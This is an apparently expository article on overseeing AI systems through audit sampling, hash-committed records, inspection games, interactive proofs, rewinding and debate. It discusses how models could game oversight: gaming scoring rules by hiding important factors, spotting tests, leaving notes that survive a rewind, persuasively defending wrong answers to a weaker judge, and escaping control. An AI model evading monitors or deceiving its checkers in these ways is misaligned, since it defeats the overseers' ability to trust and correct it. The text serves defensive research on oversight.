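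### Sampling in financial audits

Financial auditors have long faced the same problem, since a large company has far more transactions than anyone can check. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, sets out its rules for audit sampling in *AS 2315*.

Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every payment, and the auditor will rely on this rule if staff break it at most 5 percent of the time. Under the standard, an auditor who checks 60 payments and finds no breaches may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/60, or 5 percent. An auditor who finds two breaches may have to conclude that the risk is too high, even though two in 60 is only 3.3 percent. If the true rate were exactly 5 percent, a sample of 60 would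 contain two or fewer breaches 42 percent of the time, so finding two is weak evidence that the rate is lower.

Auditors also estimate how much money is misstated. In the standard's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds they are overstated by $3,000 in total. The sample is one-twentieth of the items, so the auditor projects an overstatement of $60,000 for all of them and compares that figure with the largest error acceptable in the accounts.

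If a single error in an item could exceed the tolerable amount, the auditor examines every item of that kind and samples only the rest. An overseer could likewise check all of the few steps on which an argument's conclusion mostly depends, or all of an agent's actions that can't be undone, and sample the others. This makes sampling usable for arguments that a single error could overturn, as long as such an error could occur at only a few known steps.

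Other rules concern what a sample can't reveal. An auditor who suspects that a company has left bills out of its books won't find them by sampling the bills in the books, and has to start from another record, such as later payments. Similarly, no sample of reasoning traces can show what a model left out of all of them, but a record of its actions might. If the paperwork for a selected payment is missing, the auditor ordinarily counts the payment as a breach instead of skipping it. An overseer who skipped traces that nobody could follow would leave out the most worrying ones.

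An auditor may also examine an item and not recognise the error in it. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, and it remains even if the auditor examines every item. The bounds in this section assume a checker who notices every flaw, so the real bounds are weaker.

Auditors may use a smaller sample if other safeguards would probably have caught the problem. Suppose an auditor accepts a 5 percent overall risk of missing a serious error, the company's own controls would miss half of these errors, and the auditor's other tests would miss 30 percent of the rest. The sample can then have a 33 percent chance of missing the error, because $0.05/(0.5 \times 0.3) = 0.33$. At that level, about 110 clean checks would be enough to rule out a 1 percent flaw rate, instead of 300. The 30 percent has to be the miss rate for errors that the controls have already missed, so two AI monitors that tend to miss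 the same violations would justify a much smaller reduction.

### When to stop and when to expand

Election officials have a stricter rule for what to do when a sample contains errors. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the *risk limit* as the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a risk limit of 10 percent, an audit has at least a 90 percent chance of correcting a wrong outcome, whether a software bug or fraud caused it.

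In the most efficient version, auditors compare each selected ballot with the voting system's record of that same ballot. Let $m$ be the winner's margin as a share of all ballots, and $o$ the number of selected ballots on which an error inflated the margin by one vote. If there are no other errors, a 10 percent risk limit allows the audit to stop after $n$ ballots when

$$n \ge \frac{4.8 + 1.4\,o}{m}.$$

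Suppose 10,000 people voted and the winner beat the runner-up by 4,000 votes to 3,500, a margin of 5 percent. The audit can stop after 96 ballots if they all match the system's records. One error that overstated the winner's margin by a single vote raises that number to 124. If the system instead counted a ballot for the winner that was really for the runner-up, the number rises to 236.

The margin measures how robust the result is. If the margin were 0.2 percent, the audit would need 2,400 matching ballots. If it were a single vote, the formula would require 48,000 draws from 10,000 ballots, so officials would do better to count every ballot.

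Merced County in California used this method in November 2011 to check two city contests. The smaller margin was about 2.7 percent. Auditors examined 198 of the 7,120 ballots, found that all of them matched, and confirmed both results.

*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) argues that a sound rule for stopping or continuing matters more than the size of the first sample. Without such a rule, an overseer could read 300 traces, find a violation, dismiss it as a fluke and draw another 300. If 1 percent of traces are bad, each batch has a 4.9 percent chance of being clean, but the chance of at least one clean batch in ten is 40 percent. *RiLACS* (2021) treats risk-limiting audits as sequential tests, which let the checker look at the evidence after every ballot and stop as soon as it is strong enough, without exceeding the risk limit.

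The guarantee depends on officials being able to do a full count when the sample doesn't settle the matter. An overseer can't check all 10,000 daily traces, because that would take 13,300 hours. The overseer would need some other response to an unsatisfactory sample, such as withdrawing the model from that kind of work, and would have to commit to it before the first draw.

### Fixing the evidence before the draw

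A sample is reliable only if the people or systems under review don't know in advance which items will be checked. Otherwise, they can make sure those items are in order. They could also alter the records after the sample is chosen, unless the records can no longer be changed.

Colorado deals with both problems by having counties upload their records before the ballots to be checked are chosen. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), counties upload these records on the tenth day after an election, including the machine's reading of each ballot and a list of where each ballot is stored. Each file comes with a *hash*, a short code computed from its contents that would change if anyone edited the file. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a number of at least 20 digits. A published program turns that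 number into a list of ballots, and anyone can run it to confirm that officials picked the right ones. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports that Georgia state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice on 12 November 2026 to begin a record 20 risk-limiting audits.

An AI developer could copy this procedure by publishing a hash of each day's traces before drawing the sample. An outside auditor could later check that the developer had not replaced a bad trace. The hash does not show that the collection was complete, though, so the auditor would also need an independent count of the traces the model had produced, like the ballot count that Colorado requires.

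Missing records are a practical problem for AI companies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous biology content and the logging of what the filters flagged. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened.

### Checking risky items more often

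Anthropic's review combined targeted and random checks. Its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from *red-teaming*, in which people try to provoke harmful output. Staff read all 62, plus a random 30 of the roughly 380 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. By the rule of three, misuse could still be present in up to about a tenth of the red-teaming group. The random sample provides no information about transcripts that Claude Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

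Reading a larger share of the risky items gives a tighter bound on flaws among them but a looser bound on the rest. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 daily traces involve passwords, and the overseer reads 450 of these over the month and 450 of the others. If all are clean, each group has a flaw rate below about 0.67 percent. That is at most about three bad traces a day among those with passwords and 63 among the others. With 900 traces drawn from the whole collection, the bound was 33 a day in total, but all 33 could have involved passwords. When auditors divide a sample into groups, they project the errors for each group separately and then add them up.

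A model may be able to influence which items look risky. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that report how much each part of an input affected their answer. For a hiring question, the parts might include a candidate's race and punctuality. A verifier tests a part by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes, but has the resources to test only some parts. The model loses points when its report differs from the test results. Even an honest report loses some points, because a few tests give only a noisy estimate.

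If only the parts that a model reports as important are tested, the model gets its best score by reporting that nothing mattered, since that report triggers no tests. Reserving some tests for parts chosen regardless of the report makes honesty the better choice. When the researchers told five commercial models how they would be scored, the models almost always hid or reported the important parts according to which the rule rewarded. This shows that models can follow such incentives when someone states them, but not that they work them out during ordinary use. It is still a good reason to read some traces that neither the model nor its monitor has marked as suspicious.

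### Whether spot checks deter cheating

Spot checks can also prevent violations if potential violators expect to end up worse off for breaking the rules. Game theorists study this with *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources decides how often to check and the other party decides whether to break the rules.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket inspections. A passenger either pays the fare, $f$, or risks a fine, $b$, if an inspector comes, which happens with probability $p$. Dodging the fare saves no money on average once $p\,b$ reaches $f$, so the inspection rate has to be at least $f/b$. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, inspectors need to check one passenger in 20.

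A fare dodger keeps the price of the ticket even when caught. In arms control, Avenhaus assumes that a state gains $d$ from an undetected violation but loses $b$ if inspectors detect it, without keeping the gain. Cheating then has an expected value of $(1-p)\,d - p\,b$, which is negative when

$$p > \frac{d}{d+b}.$$

If the penalty is nine times the gain, a detection probability just over 10 percent is enough to make cheating a losing choice. If the penalty is 99 times the gain, just over 1 percent is enough. If a cheater who is caught only loses the gain, only certain detection removes the incentive to cheat.

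*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses the same model for an AI that proposes actions and explains them, and adds the effort of writing the explanation. If a misleading explanation takes more effort than an honest one, a slightly lower detection probability is enough. (The paper's final inequality has the two costs the wrong way round.)

The probability in these formulas is the chance of detection, which is lower than the chance of inspection if inspectors overlook things. If a model put one bad trace among a day's 10,000 and people read 30 of them, the chance of detection would be at most 0.3 percent, and the penalty would have to be more than 332 times the gain to deter it. Deterrence also weakens if inspectors are easy to recognise. In Munich, fines covered only about half the cost of ticket inspections, and Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers spotted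 the inspectors in time. A model that can detect when it is being tested has the same advantage as those fare dodgers.

It is unclear what the penalty would be for an AI model. It has no money to pay a fine, and the copy that wrote a trace usually keeps no memory of it. A developer who finds a violation can retrain the model, which may make the behaviour rarer, but this differs from a threat that the model takes into account before it acts. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train one model to solve problems and another to decide when to check it. They state explicitly that by "incentive" they mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely.

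Agarwal and colleagues still use the ticket-inspection equation for the checking rate. The solver is indifferent between behaving well and misbehaving when the checking rate equals its gain from misbehaving divided by the difference in reward between a good and a bad verdict. A harsher penalty lowers this rate, but in equilibrium it doesn't reduce misbehaviour, because the checker responds by checking less. How often the solver behaves well depends on the checker's rewards. This equilibrium is unstable in training, so they keep adjusting the rewards as the two models change. With a small coding model, this reduced confidently wrong answers by up to 52 percent.

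That result concerns checks during training, when every verdict changes the model. Once a model is in use, a spot check changes its behaviour only if the developer retrains it or if the model already acts as though detection mattered to it. If a model expected to gain enough from one success, such as escaping its developer's control, it might not be deterred by any later penalty. Penalties apply more clearly to the company that deploys the model, which can lose money, customers or a licence if a sample turns out badly.

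## Questioning one untrusted AI with an interactive proof

A random sample rarely finds a single fatal error, but for some claims a different random test finds it at least half the time. Suppose an AI multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), $A$ and $B$, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and reports the product $C$. One wrong entry among the 100 million in $C$ makes the claim $AB = C$ false. Recomputing the product in the usual way takes about $10^{12}$ multiplications.

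Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, explain a much faster test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. The overseer flips a coin for each column to get a list $t$ of 10,000 zeros and ones, computes $Bt$, then $A(Bt)$, then $Ct$, and compares the last two. If $C$ is the true product, $A(Bt)$ and $Ct$ are identical. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about $10^8$ steps, so the three multiplications in the test take about $3 \times 10^8$.

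A small case shows how an error comes to light. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose the AI reports 51 in place of 50. If both coins come up 1, $A(Bt)$ is (41, 93) but $Ct$ is (41, 94), and the overseer rejects. If the second coin comes up 0, the test ignores the second column and the error gets through.

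For matrices of any size, we can treat the coin for the wrong entry's column as the last one flipped. Its two outcomes change the difference between the lists by different amounts, so at most one of them can make the lists match. A wrong product therefore passes one test with probability at most 1/2, and twenty tests with probability below one in a million. Twenty tests take about $6 \times 10^9$ steps, roughly 170 times fewer than recomputing the product.

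The test succeeds where sampling fails because it adds many entries together, so one wrong entry changes the total. The overseer must flip the coins after the AI has reported $C$, because an AI that knew the second coin would be 0 could write anything in the second column.

### From one test to a conversation

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced *interactive proofs*. The verifier and the prover exchange messages over several rounds, and the verifier uses random numbers that the prover can't predict. This lets the verifier check claims that have no known quick test like Freivalds'.

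A technique called sum-check shows what a verifier gains by questioning the AI. Suppose $g$ is a polynomial in 30 variables, with no variable raised to a power above 3. The AI claims that the values of $g$ sum to $H$ over all the ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. There are about a billion ways, and the verifier can compute $g$ only once.

The AI first sends a polynomial in the first variable, which should equal the sum of $g$ over the other 29. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to $H$. It then sets the first variable to a random number $r_1$. The AI must then prove a smaller claim, that the sum over the other 29 variables equals the polynomial's value at $r_1$. Each round removes one variable in this way. After 30 rounds no sum is left, and the verifier computes $g$ once, at the random numbers it chose.

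If $H$ is wrong, the AI has to send a wrong polynomial in the first round, because the right one would not add up to $H$. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so for a random $r_1$ the AI almost always has another false claim to defend. The verifier can check the last claim directly. With all arithmetic modulo a prime near $2^{61}$, the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most $90/2^{61}$, which is less than one in $10^{16}$.

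Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Polynomial means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Computer scientists write this result as IP = PSPACE. The verifier's time is also polynomial, but Shamir's prover may need far more time than any real machine has.

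Protocols for *delegating computation* limit the work for both the prover and the verifier. Chen and colleagues build on one by Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. Suppose a computation has an input of length $n$ and $S$ steps, arranged in $D$ layers so that steps in the same layer don't depend on each other. The verifier's work grows roughly with $n + D$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the prover's with a fixed power of $S$. A computation with a trillion steps could therefore take far less work to check than to repeat if it has a thousand layers, but not if each step depends on the one before.

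### Proofs that a verifier can judge from a few places

An ordinary proof with one false line looks correct everywhere else. A *probabilistically checkable proof* is a longer, redundant version in which any attempt to prove a false claim leaves errors in many places, so a verifier can find one by reading a few places at random. The redundancy comes from an error-correcting code, which turns any two different messages into strings that differ in a large share of their positions. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that every claim with an ordinary certificate also has a proof of this kind.

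The prover has to compute the longer proof, and the verifier needs to know that this proof stays fixed. If the verifier simply asked an AI prover for the symbol at position 812, the AI could invent one that fits its earlier answers.

Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol prevents this with hashes, the short codes that Colorado counties publish before an election audit. The prover hashes each symbol of the proof, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, which it sends to the verifier. When the verifier asks for one symbol out of a million, the prover sends it with about 20 hashes that connect it to the hash already sent. To change a symbol without detection, the prover would have to find two different texts with the same hash, which is believed to take an impractical amount of computation. Protocols that are sound only against provers with limited computing power are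 called *arguments*. Blockchains already use short arguments of this kind.

### A person as a black box

All these methods require an explicit description of the computation. Sum-check needs a formula, and a delegation protocol needs a list of the steps. Nobody can write a step like "ask the lawyer whether this clause is acceptable" as a polynomial.

Computer scientists model such a step as an *oracle*, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. The oracle could also be a laboratory test or a database. A proof system *relativizes* if its guarantees hold for every oracle, regardless of how the oracle produces its answers. According to Chen and colleagues, AISI's alignment team considers relativizing essential for any interactive proof to be useful in AI safety. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, but debate between two AIs does, which is one reason researchers turned to debate.

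In 2025, Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no relativizing method can efficiently check every computation with a single prover. The contract from the first section shows why. Suppose it has 10,000 clauses, the lawyer would reject only one, and the AI claims they are all acceptable. The AI can send the same messages an honest AI would send if the lawyer accepted every clause. A complete protocol has to accept those messages when the contract is perfect, so the verifier can tell the two cases apart only by asking the lawyer about the bad clause. If it asks about only a few hundred clauses, it can easily miss that one, so for this claim talking to the AI is no better than asking the lawyer about a random sample.

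*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses the same technique, a cheating prover that runs the honest prover with altered answers from the oracle. The result holds even against provers with limited computing power, so hashing doesn't avoid it. Freivalds' test does avoid it because the overseer can add matrix entries together, but a lawyer can't judge a random mixture of 5,000 clauses.

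### Spot-checking answers that the AI has fixed in advance

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the claim to robust computations. They call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its result stays the same when up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the claim is that the lawyer would call most of the 10,000 clauses favourable to the tenant, and the true number is 6,000. It would take 1,000 wrong answers to change the result, so $\varepsilon$ is just under 10 percent.

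Their cheapest protocol for robust computations has four steps:

1. The AI carries out the whole computation and lists every question for the lawyer with its answer.
2. It combines the list into a single hash, as in Kilian's protocol, and sends the hash.
3. It proves, with a short argument, that it has a list that matches the hash, and that with those answers the computation asks exactly those questions and gives the claimed result.
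4. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, has the AI reveal them, and puts the same questions to the lawyer. One mismatch is enough to reject.

If the claimed result is false, more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the listed answers must be wrong. By the sampling formula from the previous section, the probability that all $2/\varepsilon$ checks miss the wrong answers is less than 14 percent. In the example, this means about 20 questions to the lawyer, and 60 would lower that probability to about 0.2 percent. For a robustness of 1 percent, the protocol needs 200 questions per run.

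These are the same numbers as for an ordinary random sample. Step 3 saves the overseer work by guaranteeing that the AI asked the right questions and processed the answers correctly. An overseer who only sampled the answers would have to trust the AI's processing or redo it, which may take millions of steps.

Step 3 matters most when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, whether a liability clause needs review may depend on how the lawyer read the definitions. Chen and colleagues also have a version that is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power, but this dependence increases the work it requires. With $d$ levels of dependent questions, it needs about $d/\varepsilon$ human judgements, and the verifier's own computation grows with the number of questions.

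They also show that one question is enough, without any robustness, if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, much as a smooth curve can be drawn through a set of points. The verifier then asks for the value at one random point on the curve, which depends on every entry in the database. Somebody has to compute that value reliably, and when the oracle is a person's judgement, the points between real questions have no meaning.

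### Rewinding the model

An overseer who runs an AI model can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another question, and the model will have no memory of the first. Verifiers usually can't do this. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use this ability to build a protocol they call a *rewindable interactive proof*.

The AI computes a redundant version of its proof, including the oracle's answers, but doesn't send or hash it. The verifier then saves the model's state and restores it before every question about the proof. The restored model has no record of the verifier's other questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. This has much the same effect as questioning several suspects in separate rooms.

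This replaces the hashes, so the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider that an advantage because AI is making cryptographic assumptions less certain.

The table compares the resources needed for a computation with $\ell$ questions to the oracle in $d$ levels, $D$ layers of steps and an input of length $n$. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

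| Protocol | Oracle questions | Verifier's other work | Honest prover's work | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, without cryptography | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d(\varepsilon \ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n)$ | a fixed power of the computation's size | any prover |
| Chen and colleagues, with hashes | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon + n$ | a fixed power of the computation's size | provers that can't break the cryptography |
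| Guan and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon + n$ plus the output's length, after reading the computation once | proportional to the computation's size | any prover that the verifier can fully rewind |

The guarantee fails if the model has any storage outside the saved state. For example, an agent that can write to a file or message another system could leave itself a note that survives the rewind. The verifier also has to control the machine that runs the model. A developer does, but a customer or regulator who reaches the model through the developer's service would have to trust the developer to restore the state honestly, unless special hardware enforced the restoration.

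Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small image classifier that takes only six pixels of an image as input and identifies the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and checked whether it classified most of them as a given digit. The number of views ranged from 256 to $2^{26}$, or about 67 million.

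The verifier asked the classifier a median of about 76 questions, and this number hardly changed with the number of views because the majority was robust. Overturning it took wrong answers on about 31 percent of the views, so each random check of a false result had at least a 31 percent chance of exposing it. The probability that all 76 checks miss is at most $0.69^{76}$, or about one in two trillion.

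The protocol saved the verifier time only when there were more than about seven million views. With 256 views, the verifier took about 7,000 times as long as direct computation, and with 67 million it took about an eighth as long. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation. These comparisons make the protocol look worse because the classifier's answers were read from a table, which took a fraction of a nanosecond each. If each answer took a person a minute, reducing 67 million questions to 76 would matter far more than the verifier's computing time.

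The experiment shows that the protocol runs and how much work it takes, but the task didn't need it. Guan and colleagues point out that a verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. They also picked 50 images for which the result was robust, and didn't count the work of restoring the prover's state, which for a large model means copying a lot of data each time.

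### How well real work fits the model

In all of these protocols, the verifier has an exact description of the computation and lacks only the resources to carry it out. An overseer can write such a description for "ask about every clause and count the favourable answers", but nobody has written one for judging whether a research plan is sound. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could work without a description. They see this as the situation of an overseer who doesn't know how to do the task the AI is learning. As with a machine-checked proof, the guarantee covers the result but not the model's reasoning trace.

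The protocols also treat the person's answers as correct by definition. They model the person as an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question, whatever came before it, but a lawyer may judge a clause differently late in the day or after reading a worse one. If the lawyer is consistently wrong about some type of clause, the protocol will confirm a wrong result.

Inconsistency mostly hurts honest provers. The AI has to list an answer for every question in the computation. Asking the lawyer all of them would defeat the purpose, so the AI would have to predict most of the answers. Suppose its predictions differ from what the lawyer says on 1 percent of questions. A result with a robustness of 1 percent requires 200 checks, and all 200 would match only 13 percent of the time. An honest AI would usually fail, even though errors that rare could not have changed the result. Tolerating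 a few mismatches would help, but it would require a larger sample to give the same protection.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several experts and taking the majority answer. That protects against occasional human slips, but it doesn't make the claim that every clause is acceptable robust. If five lawyers each review 10,000 clauses, they give 50,000 answers, and three false answers about a single bad clause are enough to hide it. Because the result can tolerate only two wrong answers in 50,000, the protocol would call for 50,000 checks. An overseer would have to ask a different question, such as how many clauses are acceptable, and accept a less exact answer. Neither 2026 construction comes with evidence about how many real oversight tasks are robust, which Chen and colleagues list as a topic for future study.

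Chiesa and colleagues offer a way to check brittle claims as well. The person or laboratory digitally signs each answer, and the AI proves that it has a valid signature for every answer it used, so the verifier doesn't have to ask any question again. But someone has to give and sign every answer once, so the 10,000 clauses still require 10,000 judgements. The method saves work when the answers already exist, as with laboratory results, or when many parties want to check the same conclusion. It also relies on the signer to sign only genuine answers.

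The main result of Chiesa and colleagues concerns confidential data. For example, an employer might want proof that a doctor would find an employee fit for work, without seeing the medical records. They prove that, without signatures, no protocol can provide this kind of privacy for every computation with an oracle, even if the verifier does as much work as the computation requires.

### When the person doing the checking makes mistakes

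Zhang and colleagues give the person a different role. In their model, the person is the verifier, who questions a language model and carries out each check, sometimes wrongly. Let $q$ be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and $c$ the smallest chance that the person does it correctly. A false claim is sure to fail only if the person makes no mistake and the check exposes the error, so it passes with probability at most

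$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q).$$

In Freivalds' test, the chance $q$ that a wrong product passes one test is at most 1/2. Taking $q$ as 1/2, a reviewer who makes no mistakes needs five passed tests to bring the chance of accepting a wrong product below 5 percent. If the reviewer does each test correctly only 90 percent of the time, $\bar{q}$ rises to 0.55 and the reviewer needs six tests. But a mistake can also make a correct product fail, and the chance of doing all six tests without a mistake is $0.9^6$, or 53 percent. Adding tests lowers the chance of accepting a false claim but raises the chance of rejecting a true one, and for some reviewers no number of tests keeps both acceptably low.

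Splitting a large check into small ones can help if the small ones are much easier to do correctly. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a product of 20-by-20 matrices with the same total effort. They aim to accept a false claim at most 5 percent of the time and a true one at least 90 percent of the time. Direct multiplication would expose any error, but they assume the reviewer does it correctly only 93.8 percent of the time, so a false claim could pass in 6.2 percent of cases. Five Freivalds tests lower this to 3.3 percent and still accept a true claim at least 91.1 percent of the time. Four tests would accept too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones.

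The advantage depends on how difficult each task is assumed to be. Halving the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication allowed it to meet both targets too.

Brittle claims still take a lot of checking in this model. In one of the paper's examples, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. A schedule with ten sessions has 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has to be in two rooms at once. If the organiser picks requirements at random and does each check correctly 90 percent of the time, they need 332 passed checks to accept the claim with a 5 percent risk of error. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker, and would establish whether the claim is true if the organiser made no mistakes.

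The organiser may prefer to follow up on suspicious-looking answers from the AI. This may well find conflicts sooner, but a passed check counts as evidence only if it had a known chance of exposing an error, whatever the AI replied. Zhang and colleagues therefore draw a fixed share of the checks at random and let the organiser choose the rest, though only the random checks add to the guaranteed evidence.

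They also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another without any prescribed checks. In one set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether to accept them. Haiku accepted 6 percent. When Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed to stay convincing, Haiku accepted 9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

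When Sonnet 4.6 answered the same questions without instructions to deceive, Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 percent of its correct first answers unchanged, and 15 percent of the wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25 percent of the correct answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones, so its approval didn't indicate that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only the parts it understood. The simulations involved no people, so they don't show how large $c$ is for a human reviewer.

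## Letting two AIs argue before a judge who reads little

A questioner who knows less than the AI it questions may challenge the wrong parts of an answer, as Haiku seemed to do. In *debate*, a second AI as capable as the first does the challenging, and a person judges. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs this way in *AI safety via debate*. Two AIs, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

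Irving and colleagues give the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees a single line of argument rather than a full comparison of the two places, and relies on each debater to have made the strongest reply available. Debate therefore works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat whether that is true as an empirical question for each setting.

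### Finding one wrong step in a trillion

The theory is clearest for a computation. Suppose Alice has run one with $2^{40}$ steps, about 1.1 trillion, and Bob says her result is wrong. Repeating it at one step per second would take a person about 35,000 years. In a debate, Alice gives the state of the computation at its halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the error. Alice then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and so on. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after 40 rounds the judge has only a single step to check.

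For example, Alice might falsely claim that doubling 1 eight times gives 250, when it gives 256. She says the value was 16 after four doublings, which is right, so Bob picks the second half. She says it was 64 after six, which is also right, so Bob picks the last two steps. If she then says it was 125 after seven, Bob picks the seventh step, and to expose the lie the judge only has to notice that twice 64 is not 125.

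Bob can always do this when Alice's result is wrong, because each disputed stretch starts from a correct value and ends at a wrong one. If he picks the first half when the midpoint is wrong and the second half when it is right, the new stretch also starts correct and ends wrong. When Alice's result is right and she answers truthfully, every stretch is correct, and Bob loses whichever one he picks.

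A random sample small enough to check would almost certainly miss one wrong step in a trillion. Debate can handle such a brittle argument because Bob looks for the flaw and the judge only has to recognise it. For the contract with 10,000 clauses, questioning a single AI was no better than sampling, but debate needs only one round. Alice says that the lawyer would accept every clause, Bob names one that the lawyer would reject, and the lawyer reads it.

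Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE by hearing two AIs debate, provided both play perfectly. Unlike the equivalent result for a single prover, this one still holds when some of the steps are human judgements. As a first test, they had two programs reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see only six. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

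The judge's work in the halving protocol also depends on the size of the computation's state at each step. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge has to confirm that each of the 40 or so intermediate states is valid, and a single state could be the entire contents of a program's memory. Bob's work is the larger problem, because he may have to run all $2^{40}$ steps himself to know which half is wrong. The 2018 theory assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

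### Writing out the whole argument

*Doubly-efficient debate* limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed it for tasks like the contract, in which some steps are questions of human judgement. Alice writes out every step of the task, including her prediction of how a person would answer each question. Bob points to one step he considers wrong. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one human judgement.

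If the task takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about $T \log T$, and the human work doesn't grow with $T$. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, because an honest Bob can check every step Alice has written. People give judgements only during training. Once the model is in use, the overseer accepts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

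People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the protocol also has a version for noisy judgements. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out studies with clearly flawed methods. For each study, she estimates the probability that a person would call it flawed, say 75 percent. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge asks many raters and checks whether about 75 percent of them call the study flawed.

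Small errors in Alice's probabilities can add up over a long task, so this version of the theorem assumes a form of robustness, meaning that an error of $\delta$ in each human answer's probability changes the probability of the final result by at most $K\delta$. The number of human judgements then grows with $K^2$ and doesn't depend on the length of the task. With the constants in the written protocol and $K = 1$, the judge would still have to collect about 20 million answers to settle one dispute. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, and a version of the theorem that the researchers checked in Lean uses different ones.

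### How few bits a judge can read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of a debate's transcript the judge has to read. They describe the task as a *circuit*, a network of gates that each combine two yes-or-no values into one. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob either accepts them all or gives the location of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location, Alice's value for that gate and her values for its two inputs. With $s$ gates, this takes

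$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For $2^{40}$ gates, the judge reads 43 bits out of more than a trillion, and 40 of the 43 only tell the judge where to look.

A judge can't get by with much less. Each bit the judge reads can send them to one of two places next, so a judge who reads $\ell$ bits can reach at most about $2^\ell$ places. If the answer depends on every bit of an input of length $n$, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading about $\log_2 n$ bits. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is about 20. The paper gives 20 as the approximate number of bits the judge must read whatever the problem, but its own construction requires more when the circuit is much larger than the input.

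These results concern debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who knows the whole circuit. The judge can also understand a gate on its own, but a sentence in a legal argument may mean little to someone who hasn't read the definitions. We don't yet know whether a judge could decide correctly after reading so little of a debate between language models, and experimental debates look quite different. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the debaters write three rounds of free text under a word limit, with instructions to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic.

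### Flaws that neither debater can find

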